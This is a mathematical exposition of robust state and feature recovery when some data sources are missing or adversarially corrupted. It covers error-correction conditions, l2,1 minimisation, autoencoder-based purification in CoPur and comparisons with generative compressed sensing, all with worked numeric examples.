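Removing the source with the largest residual and fitting the others again works when only the fifth source is false, but it can fail when two sources are false. Suppose sources 2 and 4 both send 10, so the server receives (2, 10, 2, 10, 2). Least squares gives t = 46/11, or 4.18. The honest sources have residuals of −2.18 and the false ones only 1.64, so the server would remove an honest source first.

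### Filling in missing blocks

Let Ω be the set of sources that report, and let U_Ω contain their rows of U. The server has to solve

h_Ω = U_Ω z.

It can do so for every possible z exactly when U_Ω has full column rank, meaning that its columns are still linearly independent. If they are not, some nonzero v satisfies U_Ω v = 0. The factor lists z and z + v then produce the same received blocks but different missing ones, and no method can choose between them. If U_Ω does have full column rank, the solution is

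z = (U_ΩᵀU_Ω)⁻¹U_Ωᵀh_Ω,

and the server fills in the gaps with the corresponding entries of Uz. On a curved manifold, the condition of Liu and colleagues is similarly that no two different vectors agree in every received block.

In the five-source example, a single reading is enough to recover all the missing values. If only source 4 reports, its reading of 4 gives t = 2, which determines the other readings.

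The result changes if the last two sources also respond to a second factor s. The honest readings are then (t, 2t, t, 2t + s, t + s), which for t = 2 and s = 3 gives (2, 4, 2, 7, 5), and the matrix U gains a second column, (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). If source 5 sends no reading, the server can still use source 4 to compute s = 7 − 4 = 3, so the missing reading must be 2 + 3 = 5. If neither source 4 nor source 5 sends a reading, the remaining rows of U have only zeros in the second column, so the server has no information about s.

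### How many false blocks can the server correct?

In the version with two factors, suppose source 5 sends 9 instead of 5. The server receives (2, 4, 2, 7, 9). The first three values all give t = 2, but source 4 then implies s = 3 and source 5 implies s = 7. The server detects the conflict but cannot tell which of the two readings is false, so an honest majority, here four of the five sources, is not enough to correct the error.

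Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) prove in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that the server can correct any q false blocks if and only if every nonzero vector of the subspace has more than 2q nonzero blocks.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that some nonzero v in the subspace has at most 2q nonzero blocks. Those blocks can be split into two groups of at most q each. If the honest vector is l, an attacker who controls the first group can add v's entries in those blocks. If the honest vector is l + v, an attacker who controls the second group can subtract v's entries in those blocks. The server receives the same vector in both cases.

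The condition is also sufficient. If two distinct honest vectors each differed from the received vector in at most q blocks, they would differ from each other in at most 2q blocks. Their difference would then be a nonzero vector in the subspace with at most 2q nonzero blocks, which the condition rules out.

In the two-factor version, the subspace contains (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which has only two nonzero blocks, so the server can't correct even one false source in general. In the original example, every nonzero vector is a multiple of (1, 2, 1, 2, 1) and has five nonzero blocks. Since 5 is more than 2 × 2, the server can correct any two false sources.

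Error-correcting codes use the same arithmetic. A code adds extra symbols to a message so that any two valid codewords differ in many positions. Its minimum distance D is the smallest number of positions in which two codewords differ. Here the honest vectors are the codewords and the blocks are the symbols. The difference between two honest vectors is also in the subspace, so D is the smallest number of nonzero blocks in any nonzero vector of the subspace.

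| Task | Requirement | One shared factor (D = 5) | Second factor in sources 4 and 5 (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in m missing blocks | m < D | any 4 | any 1 |
| Detect q false blocks | q < D | any 4 | any 1 |
| Correct q false blocks | 2q < D | any 2 | none |
| Fill in m and correct q | m + 2q < D | for example, 1 missing and 1 false | none |

The last requirement follows because deleting m blocks reduces the distance by at most m. In the original example, suppose source 1 is silent and sources 3 and 5 both send 5. The server receives (?, 4, 5, 4, 5), in which two readings support t = 2 and two support t = 5. If the attacker silences one of ten sources and falsifies two others, the distance must be at least 6.

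*Secure State Estimation* (2015) applies the same reasoning to the sensors of a control system. In one example, any two of five sensors are enough to determine the system's state, but one is not always enough. The distance is then 4, so the server can correct one false sensor but not two. The later *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) states the limit in terms of missing sensors. If θ is the largest number of sensors that can be lost, whichever they are, while the rest still determine the state, the server can correct fewer than (θ + 1)/2 false ones.

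A code's designer can choose the matrix to make the distance large, whereas Fawzi and colleagues take a physical system as given. They show that for almost all linear systems, observed for enough time steps, the server can correct any number of false sensors below half the total, so up to two out of five or four out of ten. "Almost all" means that exceptions have probability zero if the coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous range. Features that depend on private factors are an exception, because a private factor gives U exact zeros in the rows of every other source.

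Readings taken over time can provide redundancy that a single feature vector lacks. If a position sensor reads 10 metres and then 13 a second later, the two readings imply a speed of 3 metres per second, which the server can compare with a speedometer. The analysis by Fawzi and colleagues requires a known model of how the system changes and assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. A definition in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) makes the same assumption about the attacker. Once the number of time steps equals the number of variables in the state, further readings do not increase the number of sensors that can be corrected. A server that treats each feature vector separately, as in *CoPur*, does not use this information.

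The number of features sets another limit. In *From Sparse Signals to Sparse Residuals for Robust Sensing*, a study of how a server can find unreliable sensors in a network, Kekatos and Giannakis (2010) show that correcting any q false blocks out of M requires any M − 2q blocks to be enough to determine all k factors. If each block has b features, then (M − 2q)b must be at least k. According to the *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, each of the ten ExtraSensory sources sends 32 features. To correct any three false blocks, a linear subspace for these features could therefore have at most 4 × 32 = 128 dimensions.

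Meeting this limit does not guarantee recovery. In the earlier design with four independent sources, any two blocks contain 120 numbers for 40 factors, yet the server cannot correct a single false block.

### Counting disagreements

When the distance is large enough, the server can recover the honest vector by choosing the z that disagrees with the fewest blocks:

minimise over z the number of sources i with hᵢ ≠ Uᵢz.

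When sources 2 and 4 both send 10, t = 2 disagrees with two sources and t = 5 disagrees with three. Every other value disagrees with all five. Choosing the value with the fewest disagreements therefore gives the correct answer, 2.

The correction fails when sources 1, 3 and 5 all send 5. The server receives (5, 4, 5, 4, 5), which disagrees with t = 5 in two entries and with t = 2 in three. A distance of 5 allows correction of at most two false entries, and here there are three. The same vector could have come from t = 5 with sources 2 and 4 false, so no method can be right in both cases.

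Counting is computationally difficult. Kekatos and Giannakis prove that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Their proof turns each equation in an inconsistent linear system into one source, which shows that the problem is at least as hard as satisfying as many of those equations as possible, a task already known to be NP-hard. The direct approach checks whether all M sources agree, then every group of M − 1, and so on, but the number of groups soon becomes enormous.

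Lee and colleagues reduce the search when the server can correct q false blocks. The server chooses a number w between q and 2q. For each possible set of w sources, it leaves out that set, fits z to the remaining sources by least squares, and counts how many of all M sources disagree with the fit. At least one set contains all the false sources, so leaving it out gives an exact fit. The server can stop once it finds a fit with at most q disagreements, because only the honest vector can have so few.

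For the five-source example with q = 2, the server can take w = 4 and test the value of t that each source implies on its own, which gives five candidates. Ten sources with q = 3 give 120 candidates, which a computer can check almost instantly, but 100 sources with q = 30 give about 3 × 10²⁵. NP-hardness is therefore a serious obstacle for large sensor networks but not for a linear problem with ten sources. On a curved manifold, however, each candidate would need its own nonlinear fit.

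Even honest readings are noisy and never fit exactly, so the server in the example has to tolerate small differences. If honest readings are within 0.1 of their true values, it can ignore differences up to 0.2 and count only larger ones as disagreements. With at most two false sources, a value of t taken from an honest reading will have at most two disagreements. Any value with so few disagreements fits at least three sources, at least one of which must be honest. That source's reading is within 0.1 of its true value and within 0.2 of the fitted one, so the estimate of t is off by at most 0.3.

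### Replacing the count with a sum of lengths

Candes and Tao made large problems of this kind tractable by minimising the sum of absolute errors instead of the number of errors. This turns the search into a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. They proved that, under suitable conditions on the matrix, the method recovers the original numbers exactly, however large the false entries are.

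Their method treats each number separately, whereas an attacker who controls a source can change its whole block. Kekatos and Giannakis therefore minimise the sum of the lengths of the block errors,

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − Uᵢz‖₂.

This sum is the ℓ2,1 norm of the error, which adds up the Euclidean lengths of the errors in each block. A block with errors of 3 and 4 contributes 1 to the count of false blocks, 5 to the ℓ2,1 norm, 7 to the sum of absolute errors and 25 to the sum of squares. The ℓ2,1 problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. *CoPur* uses the same norm for curved manifolds.

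When each source sends one number, the ℓ2,1 norm is just the sum of absolute errors. If the fifth source sends 12, the sum is

6|t − 2| + |t − 12|,

because the four honest sources have a combined coefficient of 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6. Raising t from 2 to 2.1 reduces the fifth source's error by 0.1 but adds 0.6 to the others, so the minimum is at t = 2. It would still be there if the fifth source sent 1,002. A squared error has more influence on the fit the larger it is, but the influence of an unsquared length is limited however far away the false block is.

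The result is a weighted median. Each source gives an estimate hᵢ/uᵢ of t, weighted by uᵢ, its coefficient in U. A median makes sense here, though not for raw blocks, because U converts the readings into estimates of the same factor.

The weights can also lead to the wrong answer. If sources 2 and 4 both send 10, the sum is

3|t − 2| + 4|t − 5|,

which equals 12 at t = 2 but only 9 at t = 5. The two false sources outweigh the three honest ones. If sources 1, 3 and 5 send 5, the weights are reversed and the minimum is at the correct value.

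| False sources | Received vector | Least squares | Fewest disagreements | Absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sends 12 | (2, 4, 2, 4, 12) | 2.91 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 send 10 | (2, 10, 2, 10, 2) | 4.18 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 3 and 5 send 5 | (5, 4, 5, 4, 5) | 2.82 | 5 | 2 |

### When the replacement succeeds

The ℓ2,1 method recovers the honest vector if every nonzero vector v of the subspace has more weight on the honest blocks than on the false ones:

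Σ_honest ‖vᵢ‖₂ > Σ_false ‖vᵢ‖₂.

The literature on robust regression calls this the range space property. The proof in the *Supplemental Material for CoPur* compares the honest vector l with any other vector l + v in the subspace. At l, the honest blocks have no error and each false block has an error of length ‖eᵢ‖₂. At l + v, an honest block has an error of length ‖vᵢ‖₂. A false block has an error of eᵢ − vᵢ, whose length is at least ‖eᵢ‖₂ − ‖vᵢ‖₂. Moving from l to l + v therefore raises the total by at least

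Σ_honest ‖vᵢ‖₂ − Σ_false ‖vᵢ‖₂.

If this quantity is always positive, l is the only minimum. The quantity does not depend on the size of the corruption, so the attacker gains nothing by sending larger numbers.

If the inequality fails for some v, the attacker can add v to the false blocks. The vector l + v then fits those blocks exactly, and its total error is no larger than that of l. Sources 2 and 4 do this when they send 10, using v = (3, 6, 3, 6, 3), which has a weight of 12 on the false blocks and 9 on the honest ones.

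A server usually doesn't know which sources are false, so the inequality must hold for every set of q sources. Kekatos and Giannakis prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the ℓ2,1 method to correct any q false blocks. It also guarantees that counting works. In the five-source example, the condition holds for q = 1, where the worst case is a weight of 2 against 5 for the other sources. It fails for q = 2 because sources 2 and 4 have a combined weight of 4 against 3 for the other sources. The ℓ2,1 method can therefore correct any one false source in this example, while counting can correct any two.

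Absolute errors still give the right answer when sources 1, 3 and 5 are false, even though counting fails. Liu and colleagues point out that once the attacker has chosen the false sources, the inequality only has to hold for that set, and here it holds by 4 to 3. But the server cannot know in advance that the false sources are 1, 3 and 5 rather than 2 and 4.

In robust regression, the condition is summarised by a leverage constant, which Liu and colleagues extend to blocks. For q false blocks, the constant is the smallest share of a vector's total weight that falls on the remaining blocks, over all nonzero vectors in the subspace and all choices of the q blocks. Recovery is guaranteed if the constant is above 0.5. In the example, it is 5/7 (0.71) for one false source and 3/7 (0.43) for two. If all five sources sent the same number, it would be 0.8 for one false source and 0.6 for two, and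 the method could correct any two false sources.

In this simple case, the server can equalize the weights by dividing the readings from sources 2 and 4 by 2. The honest vector becomes (t, t, t, t, t), and the absolute-error method becomes an ordinary median. The method can then correct any two false sources, but it loses its ability to correct sources 1, 3 and 5 together. Rescaling is less helpful when there are several factors, because the source with the most weight can differ between directions in the subspace, and it cannot create redundancy for a private factor.

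For larger subspaces, the condition is hard to verify. Kekatos and Giannakis call it "impossible to check in practice". Liu and colleagues mention an existing algorithm that computes the leverage constant for single entries, but leave extending it to blocks for future work. A server could therefore use the ℓ2,1 method without knowing how many false sources it can tolerate.

More is known about random matrices. If the entries of U are independent draws from a normal distribution and the blocks are long enough, Kekatos and Giannakis show that the method succeeds with high probability when the fraction of false sources is below

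(1 − √γ)/2,

where γ is the number of factors divided by the number of features. The corresponding limit for counting is (1 − γ)/2. With ten sources and a quarter as many factors as features, the ℓ2,1 method can correct two false sources and counting can correct three. These figures are probably optimistic for real features, whose private factors concentrate weight in single blocks.

In experiments by Candes and Tao, recovery worked with far more false entries than their theory guarantees. They drew random matrices, corrupted randomly chosen entries and ran 100 trials for each setting. With twice as many entries as unknowns, minimising the sum of absolute errors recovered the original numbers every time as long as fewer than about 17% of the entries were false. With four times as many, the limit was about 34%. Their theorem guaranteed recovery in the first case only up to about 0.02%, or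 one entry in more than 4,000, and they described their numerical bounds as too pessimistic. However, the false entries had random positions and values, and an attacker who chose both could do more damage.

Kekatos and Giannakis also tried to bring the method closer to counting by replacing the sum of lengths with a sum of logarithms, which penalises a large error only slightly more than a moderate one. Their algorithm starts from the ℓ2,1 solution and repeatedly solves a weighted version of the problem, in which blocks with small errors receive more weight. In their simulations, this identified the reliable sensors more often. But it can reinforce an initial mistake. When sources 2 and 4 send 10, the algorithm starts at t = 5, where the false sources have no error, and gives those sources even more weight. If 0.1 is added to each error before taking logarithms, the new objective is lower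 at t = 2, but the algorithm never reaches that point.

### Large errors and small noise together

Feature vectors usually contain a little noise in every block as well as large corruption in a few. *Highly robust error correction by convex programming* extends the linear program to this combination and still recovers the original numbers exactly when the small errors are zero. For blocks, Kekatos and Giannakis estimate the factors and the corruption together by minimising

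½‖h − Uz − e‖₂² + λ Σᵢ ‖eᵢ‖₂.

The first term allows for noise, and the second favours solutions in which most blocks of e are zero. For a given z, the best eᵢ is zero whenever the error in block i has length at most λ. The method therefore treats errors up to λ as noise and penalises their squared length, as in least squares. Beyond λ, the penalty grows only linearly with the length of the error.

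With λ = 1, the solution is t = 2.1 whether the fifth source sends 12 or 1,002. Least squares gives 92.9 for 1,002. A larger λ tolerates more noise but gives a false source more influence. The method does not solve the problem of unequal weights either. If sources 2 and 4 send 10, it gives t = 4.6, close to the false value. Liu and colleagues also note that it has no recovery guarantee for noisy data.

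## How are features recovered when the manifold is curved and learned?

When the manifold is flat, the server has the matrix U and can test any candidate vector l against it, requiring l = Uz for some z. A curved manifold has no such matrix, so Liu and colleagues use a trained autoencoder with encoder E and decoder D, and require D(E(l)) = l.

Suppose five compasses each send the cosine and sine of the same heading. An uncorrupted block, the pair sent by one compass, is (1, 0) for north and (−1, 0) for south. Joining the five blocks gives a vector with ten entries, but only the heading varies, so the uncorrupted vectors form a closed curve. A perfect autoencoder would use the heading as its code and rebuild all five blocks from it.

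### Training and purification

The server trains the autoencoder before any attack, on features from uncorrupted sources. It puts the clean feature vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix H and minimises

‖H − D(E(H))‖_F,

the square root of the sum of all squared reconstruction errors. According to the *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, the network has four fully connected layers and a code of 150 numbers. The feature vector has 320 entries for ExtraSensory and 240 for NUS-WIDE, their four-source dataset of image and text features.

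The server then trains its classifier on the rebuilt vectors D(E(h)), instead of h, and their labels, because the classifier will also receive a rebuilt vector at prediction time.

When a new vector arrives, let Ω be the set of sources that report. Ideally, the server would find the vector on the manifold that disagrees with the fewest received blocks. As in the linear case, Liu and colleagues replace this count with a sum of lengths:

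minimise over p: Σ_Ω ‖[h − p]ᵢ‖₂, subject to D(E(p)) = p.

The sum leaves out the missing blocks, but the constraint covers all M blocks, so the solution also fills in the missing ones. Since a trained autoencoder is imperfect, a relaxed version of the problem only requires the reconstruction error of p to be at most δ.

Their program solves the relaxed problem in two stages. It first looks for a good starting point on the manifold by minimising

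Σ_Ω ‖[h − D(E(p))]ᵢ‖₂

with gradient descent, which repeatedly changes p a little in the direction that reduces the sum fastest. This search stops after 100 steps, or earlier if the gradient becomes very small. From the rebuilt vector it has found, the program then minimises

Σ_Ω ‖[h − p]ᵢ‖₂ + τ Σᵢ ‖[D(E(p)) − p]ᵢ‖₂,

where the second term is a penalty for leaving the manifold. With their setting of τ = 1,000, a reconstruction error of 0.01 costs as much as a disagreement of 10. About ten steps are enough because the starting point is already close to the solution. If l̂ is the result, the classifier receives D(E(l̂)). Each case takes a few seconds, which is fast enough for an app that makes one prediction a minute but probably too slow for a bank scoring card payments.

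Suppose the true heading is north and one compass flips the sign of its block and multiplies it by ten, sending (−10, 0). The five blocks sum to (−6, 0), so the nearest point on the curve is south, and projection would reverse all five headings. The total disagreement is 17 at south and 11 at north, where all of it comes from the false compass. It falls steadily as the candidate heading turns from south to north, so purification returns north.

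A neural network that maps corrupted vectors directly to clean ones would be faster, but Liu and colleagues doubt that a network could learn the mapping, because it would have to handle every combination of false blocks, as well as values of any size. With ten sources, of which one to three are false, there are 175 possible combinations.

### Exact recovery

Theorems 1 and 2 assume that the autoencoder rebuilds the honest vector exactly. Their conditions concern the difference v = r′ − r″ between any two distinct vectors that the decoder can produce.

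Theorem 1 covers missing blocks when all received blocks are honest. If every v is nonzero in at least one received block, the honest vector is the only solution. A single compass satisfies this condition, but a source that sends only the cosine does not, because east and west have the same cosine.

Theorem 2 allows up to q false blocks, where q is less than half the number of received blocks. For every v and every choice of q received blocks, it requires

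Σ_rest ‖vᵢ‖₂ > Σ_chosen ‖vᵢ‖₂.

The honest vector is then the only solution, whether the server minimises the sum of lengths or the number of disagreements. For the compasses, v has the same length in all five blocks. Its total length over any three blocks is therefore greater than over the other two, so the condition holds for q = 2.

The proof for the sum of lengths carries over from the linear case. Let F be a set of q received blocks that includes all the false ones, and let G contain the other received blocks. For any other candidate p with D(E(p)) = p, set v = l − p, so that h − p = e + v in every received block. The total disagreement of p is then

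Σ_G ‖vᵢ‖₂ + Σ_F ‖eᵢ + vᵢ‖₂ ≥ Σ_F ‖eᵢ‖₂ + (Σ_G ‖vᵢ‖₂ − Σ_F ‖vᵢ‖₂) > Σ_F ‖eᵢ‖₂.

The first step uses the triangle inequality. The second uses the condition, which applies because l and p are both decoder outputs. The last sum is the total disagreement of l, so l is the unique minimiser.

The proof for counting is by contradiction. If another candidate disagreed with at most q blocks, it would differ from l in at most 2q received blocks, which could be split into two groups of at most q. Since v is zero in all other received blocks, the condition would require each group to outweigh the other, which is impossible.

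Neither proof requires the manifold to be flat or even smooth, but curvature changes the set of differences v. The difference between two vectors in a linear subspace is also in the subspace, whereas the difference between two points on a curve usually lies off the curve. The condition must therefore hold for the difference between every pair of decoder outputs.

Curvature can also make the same false sources harmless in one case and dangerous in another. Suppose three sources send t and two send t², with t between 0 and 1. If the last two sources are false and both send 1, the total disagreement for a candidate t is

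3|t − t₀| + 2|t² − 1|,

where t₀ is the true value. For t₀ = 0.2, the total is 1.92 at the true value and 2.4 at t = 1, so the server recovers the right vector. For t₀ = 0.6, the total is 1.28 at the true value and only 1.2 at t = 1, so the attack succeeds. Theorem 2 guarantees recovery for q = 1 in this example but not for q = 2.

### The leverage constant

Checking every pair of decoder outputs is impractical, so Liu and colleagues also give a stricter condition that depends on a single matrix. If the decoder's last layer has no nonlinear activation function, every v has the form Wz, where W is the weight matrix of that layer. W then takes the place of U in the linear analysis, and the leverage constant for q false blocks becomes

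c = min over choices of q blocks and over z of Σ_rest ‖[Wz]ᵢ‖₂ / Σ_Ω ‖[Wz]ᵢ‖₂,

leaving out any z for which the denominator is zero. As before, a value above 0.5 guarantees recovery, provided that no v is zero in every received block.

In Liu and colleagues' toy case, all sources send identical features and one tenth of the sources are false. Every block of Wz has the same length, so the honest sources have nine tenths of the weight and c = 0.9.

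The leverage constant can be too pessimistic because W usually produces many vectors that are not differences between decoder outputs. In the example with t and t², the last layer can compute the five features from two hidden units, one holding t and the other t². The vectors Wz then have the form (a, a, a, b, b). With a = 0, each of the last two blocks has half the weight, so c is only 0.5 for one false source. This gives no guarantee, even though the condition of Theorem 2 holds on the actual curve.

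A wide last hidden layer makes the problem worse. If that layer has at least as many units as the feature vector has entries, W can usually produce any vector, including one that is nonzero in only one block. The leverage constant is then zero, no matter how redundant the honest sources are.

### When the autoencoder is imperfect

If the autoencoder rebuilds the honest vector l with a total error of at most δ, Theorems 3 and 4 bound the distance between the classifier's actual input, D(E(l̂)), and the input it would have received if the server had the honest vector, D(E(l)).

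Theorem 4 covers missing and false blocks together. It requires a distance Δ such that, for any two decoder outputs more than Δ apart and every choice of q received blocks,

Σ_rest ‖vᵢ‖₂ − Σ_chosen ‖vᵢ‖₂ > 2δ.

The recovery error then satisfies

‖D(E(l̂)) − D(E(l))‖₂ ≤ Δ,

however large the false entries are. Theorem 3 covers missing blocks alone and requires only Σ_Ω ‖vᵢ‖₂ > 2δ.

The proof follows the same steps as before, with v now defined as D(E(l)) − D(E(p)). The candidate and the honest vector can each be up to δ away from their rebuilt versions. Each gap reduces the honest vector's advantage by at most δ, so the condition contains 2δ. A candidate whose rebuilt version is more than Δ away still has a larger total than l, so it cannot be the minimum.

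Δ is easy to calculate when the ten sources are identical. If each block of v has length a, then ‖v‖₂ is √10 × a and the left side of the condition is (10 − 2q)a. This gives Δ = 2√10 δ/(10 − 2q). If all blocks arrive, the leverage constant gives a looser bound, Δ = 2δ/(2c − 1), which does not require identical sources.

| False sources out of ten | Leverage constant c | Δ from c alone | Δ for identical sources |
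|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.5δ | 0.8δ |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.3δ | 1.1δ |
| 3 | 0.7 | 5δ | 1.6δ |
| 4 | 0.6 | 10δ | 3.2δ |

As c approaches 0.5, the general bound grows without limit. So with little redundancy, even a very accurate autoencoder may allow a large recovery error. *RIP*, a short paper on collaborative inference, notes that purification may not remove malicious changes close to the manifold.

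A recovery error smaller than Δ could still change the prediction if the vector is near the classifier's decision boundary. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues suggest randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of a vector, each with different random noise, and takes a majority vote. The size of the majority determines a radius within which the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change, up to a small statistical error. If the radius around D(E(l̂)) is at least Δ, the prediction must be the same as for D(E(l)), but if it is smaller, the prediction could differ.

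An attacker can move a block much farther than any such radius, so smoothing alone would not protect the server. Purification first has to reduce the error to Δ. The guarantee covers only the effect of the attack. If the classifier would have mistaken the treadmill runner for someone lying down even without an attack, the guaranteed prediction will be wrong in the same way.

### How far does the guarantee reach?

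Liu and colleagues call their method "certifiably robust". A certificate for an individual prediction would guarantee that no attack on up to q sources could have changed it. The theorems show what would justify such a certificate, but the server cannot yet compute one for realistic features.

The theorems describe the global minimum, which gradient descent may fail to find. Replacing the count with the sum of lengths makes the linear problem convex, but the constraint D(E(p)) = p makes it non-convex again. In the compass example, if the true heading is north and two of the five compasses send (−10, 0), the total disagreement is 22 at north and 24 at south. The global minimum is therefore correct, as Theorem 2 guarantees. But the total rises to about 24.35 at a heading of 96°, then falls towards south, so gradient descent from any heading between 96° and 264° will end at south. Projecting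 the received vector onto the curve also gives south, so that projection would be a bad starting point.

The server could sometimes detect this failure. The counting proof implies that if the condition of Theorem 2 holds, any vector on the manifold that disagrees with at most q blocks must be the honest one, regardless of how the server found it. South disagrees with all five compasses, so a server designed for at most two false sources could reject it and restart the search elsewhere. With an imperfect autoencoder, the server would also have to tolerate small disagreements.

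The program also solves a slightly different problem from the one in the theorems. Theorem 4 sets a fixed limit δ on the reconstruction error, whereas the program multiplies the error by a fixed penalty of 1,000. The results can differ even without an attack. If all blocks arrive and the honest vector has a reconstruction error of at most δ, the constrained problem returns it unchanged (Theorem 5 in the *Supplemental Material for CoPur*). With the penalty, an honest vector with an error of 0.1 has an objective value of 100 if left unchanged. Its rebuilt version has a lower value, 0.1, if the autoencoder reproduces that version exactly, so the program would favor the rebuilt version. This probably makes little difference to the classifier, which receives a rebuilt vector in any case, but Theorem 4 does not automatically apply to the program.

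The redundancy condition is also hard to check. Liu and colleagues can calculate the leverage constant only in extreme cases, such as identical sources. Even for single entries, the existing algorithm has very high complexity. Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* that, even for linear data, deciding whether a server can correct any q false entries is NP-hard in general. With ten sources, the server has few sets of possibly false sources to check, but for each set it must also find the worst of infinitely many directions z.

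Counting dimensions can show that the condition fails. The NUS-WIDE feature vector has 240 entries, in four blocks of 60, one from each source. The autoencoder's activation functions are piecewise linear, so if the decoder uses all 150 numbers of its code, its outputs near a typical point form a flat 150-dimensional patch. Vectors that are nonzero only in two chosen blocks form a 120-dimensional subspace. Because 150 + 120 exceeds 240, some pairs of decoder outputs must differ only in those two blocks. One of the two blocks has at least half the weight of the difference, so Theorem 2 cannot guarantee the correction of even one false source.

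On ExtraSensory, the limit calculated earlier for correcting any three false sources is 128 dimensions. A 150-dimensional patch would exceed it, so Theorem 2 could not guarantee that correction either. The same calculation does not rule out a guarantee for any two false sources.

These calculations do not show that recovery will fail in practice. The decoder may use fewer than 150 dimensions, and some of its outputs may be vectors that honest sources never send. The condition could also hold for one particular set of false sources without holding for every set. Theorem 4 might still apply with a Δ larger than the distance between the problematic pairs, but no published calculation shows that it does for either dataset.

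The server cannot measure the reconstruction error of the honest vector behind an attacked case, because it never receives that vector. It can instead choose δ using clean examples held out from training. If 99% of those examples have an error below δ, about 99% of new honest vectors should too, provided conditions have not changed. Theorem 4 gives no guarantee for the remaining 1%.

Liu and colleagues did not smooth the classifier in the published tests, because smoothing changed accuracy under attack by less than about one percentage point. The high accuracies they report were therefore measured against particular attacks, and the individual predictions have no certificate.

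### Comparison with generative compressed sensing

A similar problem arises in compressed sensing, which reconstructs a vector l from fewer measurements than it has entries. The measurements are

y = Al + η,

where A is a known matrix and η is noise. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, assume that l lies near the range of a generator G, a network that turns a short code z into a complete vector, as a decoder does. They use gradient descent to find a code for which AG(z) is close to y.

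Their main condition also concerns pairs of network outputs. For any two outputs with difference v, it requires

‖Av‖₂ ≥ γ‖v‖₂ − κ,

where γ is positive and κ is a small allowance. Outputs that are far apart must therefore give clearly different measurements. If G has d layers with ReLU activations, the code has k numbers and l has n entries, a random Gaussian matrix with on the order of kd log n rows is enough with high probability. The reconstruction then satisfies

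‖G(ẑ) − l‖₂ ≤ 6 min_z ‖G(z) − l‖₂ + 3‖η‖₂ + 2ε.

The first term accounts for the distance between l and the generator's range, and ε is how far the measurement error reached by the search exceeds the smallest possible error.

For missing blocks, if A keeps only the received blocks and κ is zero, the condition of Bora and colleagues requires the received part of v to be at least γ times as long as v. This implies the condition of Theorem 3 with Δ = 2δ/γ.

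When blocks are false, the bound of Bora and colleagues counts the corruption as noise, so a block that is wrong by 1,000 allows a reconstruction error of 3,000. The Δ in Theorem 4 does not depend on the size of the corruption, but the theorem has the much stricter requirement that honest blocks outweigh false ones in every relevant difference.

Bora and colleagues can prove that their condition holds because they choose the measurements. Each row of a random Gaussian matrix mixes all the entries of l, so every measurement contains some information about the whole vector. A server that combines data from sensors or organisations has to use the blocks they provide. A private factor appears in only one block, and the server cannot make it redundant through any random choice.

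Bora and colleagues' theorem also allows for an imperfect search, and Theorem 4 can be adapted to do the same. If the search ends with a total disagreement at most ε above the minimum, the proof works with 2δ + ε in place of 2δ. But the server would still need a useful bound on ε. Bora and colleagues can use the final measurement error as the bound, since it is small when the noise is small and the search succeeds. The equivalent in feature recovery is the total disagreement, which remains large under a serious attack even at the honest vector. In the example with two false compasses, it is 22 at the correct heading.

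### Recovery theorems since 2017

Many later results relax the assumptions about measurements but not about the search. *A unified framework for learning with nonlinear model classes* (2023) extends the guarantees for generative models from Gaussian to more general linear measurements. *One-bit Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (2025) covers one-bit measurements but assumes that gradient descent finds a good approximate solution. A theorem in *Active Learning for Conditional Generative Compressed Sensing* (2026) likewise includes a separate term for the optimisation error.

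Hand and Voroninski proved in 2018 and 2019 that gradient descent converges globally for generative models, but they assumed that the trained generator's weights follow a Gaussian distribution. *Provable Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors via Langevin Dynamics* (2021) describes this as a strong assumption.

In *From sparse recovery to plug-and-play priors*, Joundi, Traonmilin and Aujol (2025) avoid this problem by analysing the steps of an algorithm. Each step applies an approximate projection P, such as an autoencoder or a denoising network, and then corrects the result using the measurements. In a version of their method for missing blocks, the server runs its current vector through P, keeps the new values for the missing blocks, and restores the received values in all the others.

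In the earlier example with honest vectors (t, 2t, 3t), suppose the server receives (2, ?, 6) and fills the gap with 0. Projecting (2, 0, 6) onto the line gives 2.86 for the missing entry. Restoring the 2 and the 6 and projecting again gives 3.67, and repeating this gives 3.91. The estimates approach the correct value of 4, and each step removes about 71% of the remaining error.

The theorem guarantees convergence when ρβ is less than 1. In this version of the method, ρ is the largest fraction of the length of any difference v that can lie in the missing blocks. β limits the factor by which P can increase the distance from its input to a point on the manifold. If P returns the nearest point, β is between 1 and 2, and it equals 1 for a linear subspace. With ten identical sources, ρ is 0.45 when two are missing and 0.55 when three are. In the worst case, β = 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence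 with two missing sources but not with three.

The final error bound has separate terms for measurement noise, the distance from the honest vector to the manifold, and errors in P. It does not assume that the algorithm finds a global minimum, so it describes a program's actual behaviour more accurately than Theorem 3 does. However, the framework assumes that the model set is closed under scaling, which the compass curve is not, and the server would still need to know ρ and β for its own features.

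False blocks remain a problem. Joundi and colleagues handle arbitrarily large outliers by deleting the affected measurements, which requires knowing where they are. Overexposed pixels in an image can often be located, but false blocks may be hard to locate because an attacker can send plausible numbers. With few sources, the server could run the method once for each possible set of false sources and count the blocks that disagree with each result, much as Lee and colleagues do in the linear case.

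The experiments by Joundi and colleagues also show why errors in P matter. Applying a true projection a second time changes nothing, but a trained network usually alters its own output. When they used a denoising network to sharpen 50 face images, the error after 100 further steps averaged about 11 times its lowest value. Penalising these second-pass changes during training reduced this ratio to about 1.8 but slightly lowered the best image quality. A similar penalty might help an autoencoder recover features, although they did not test this.

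*Physics Matters in PnP* (2026) gives a recovery bound for another iterative method that uses a trained neural network, and notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard. So even a theorem about the actual algorithm can depend on constants that are hard to compute for a trained model.

Halder and colleagues instead allow partial recovery. They study linear measurements with up to q false entries and identify the information that the server can always recover. To find it, they consider every way of deleting 2q measurements and keep only the linear combinations of the factors that the remaining measurements determine in every case.

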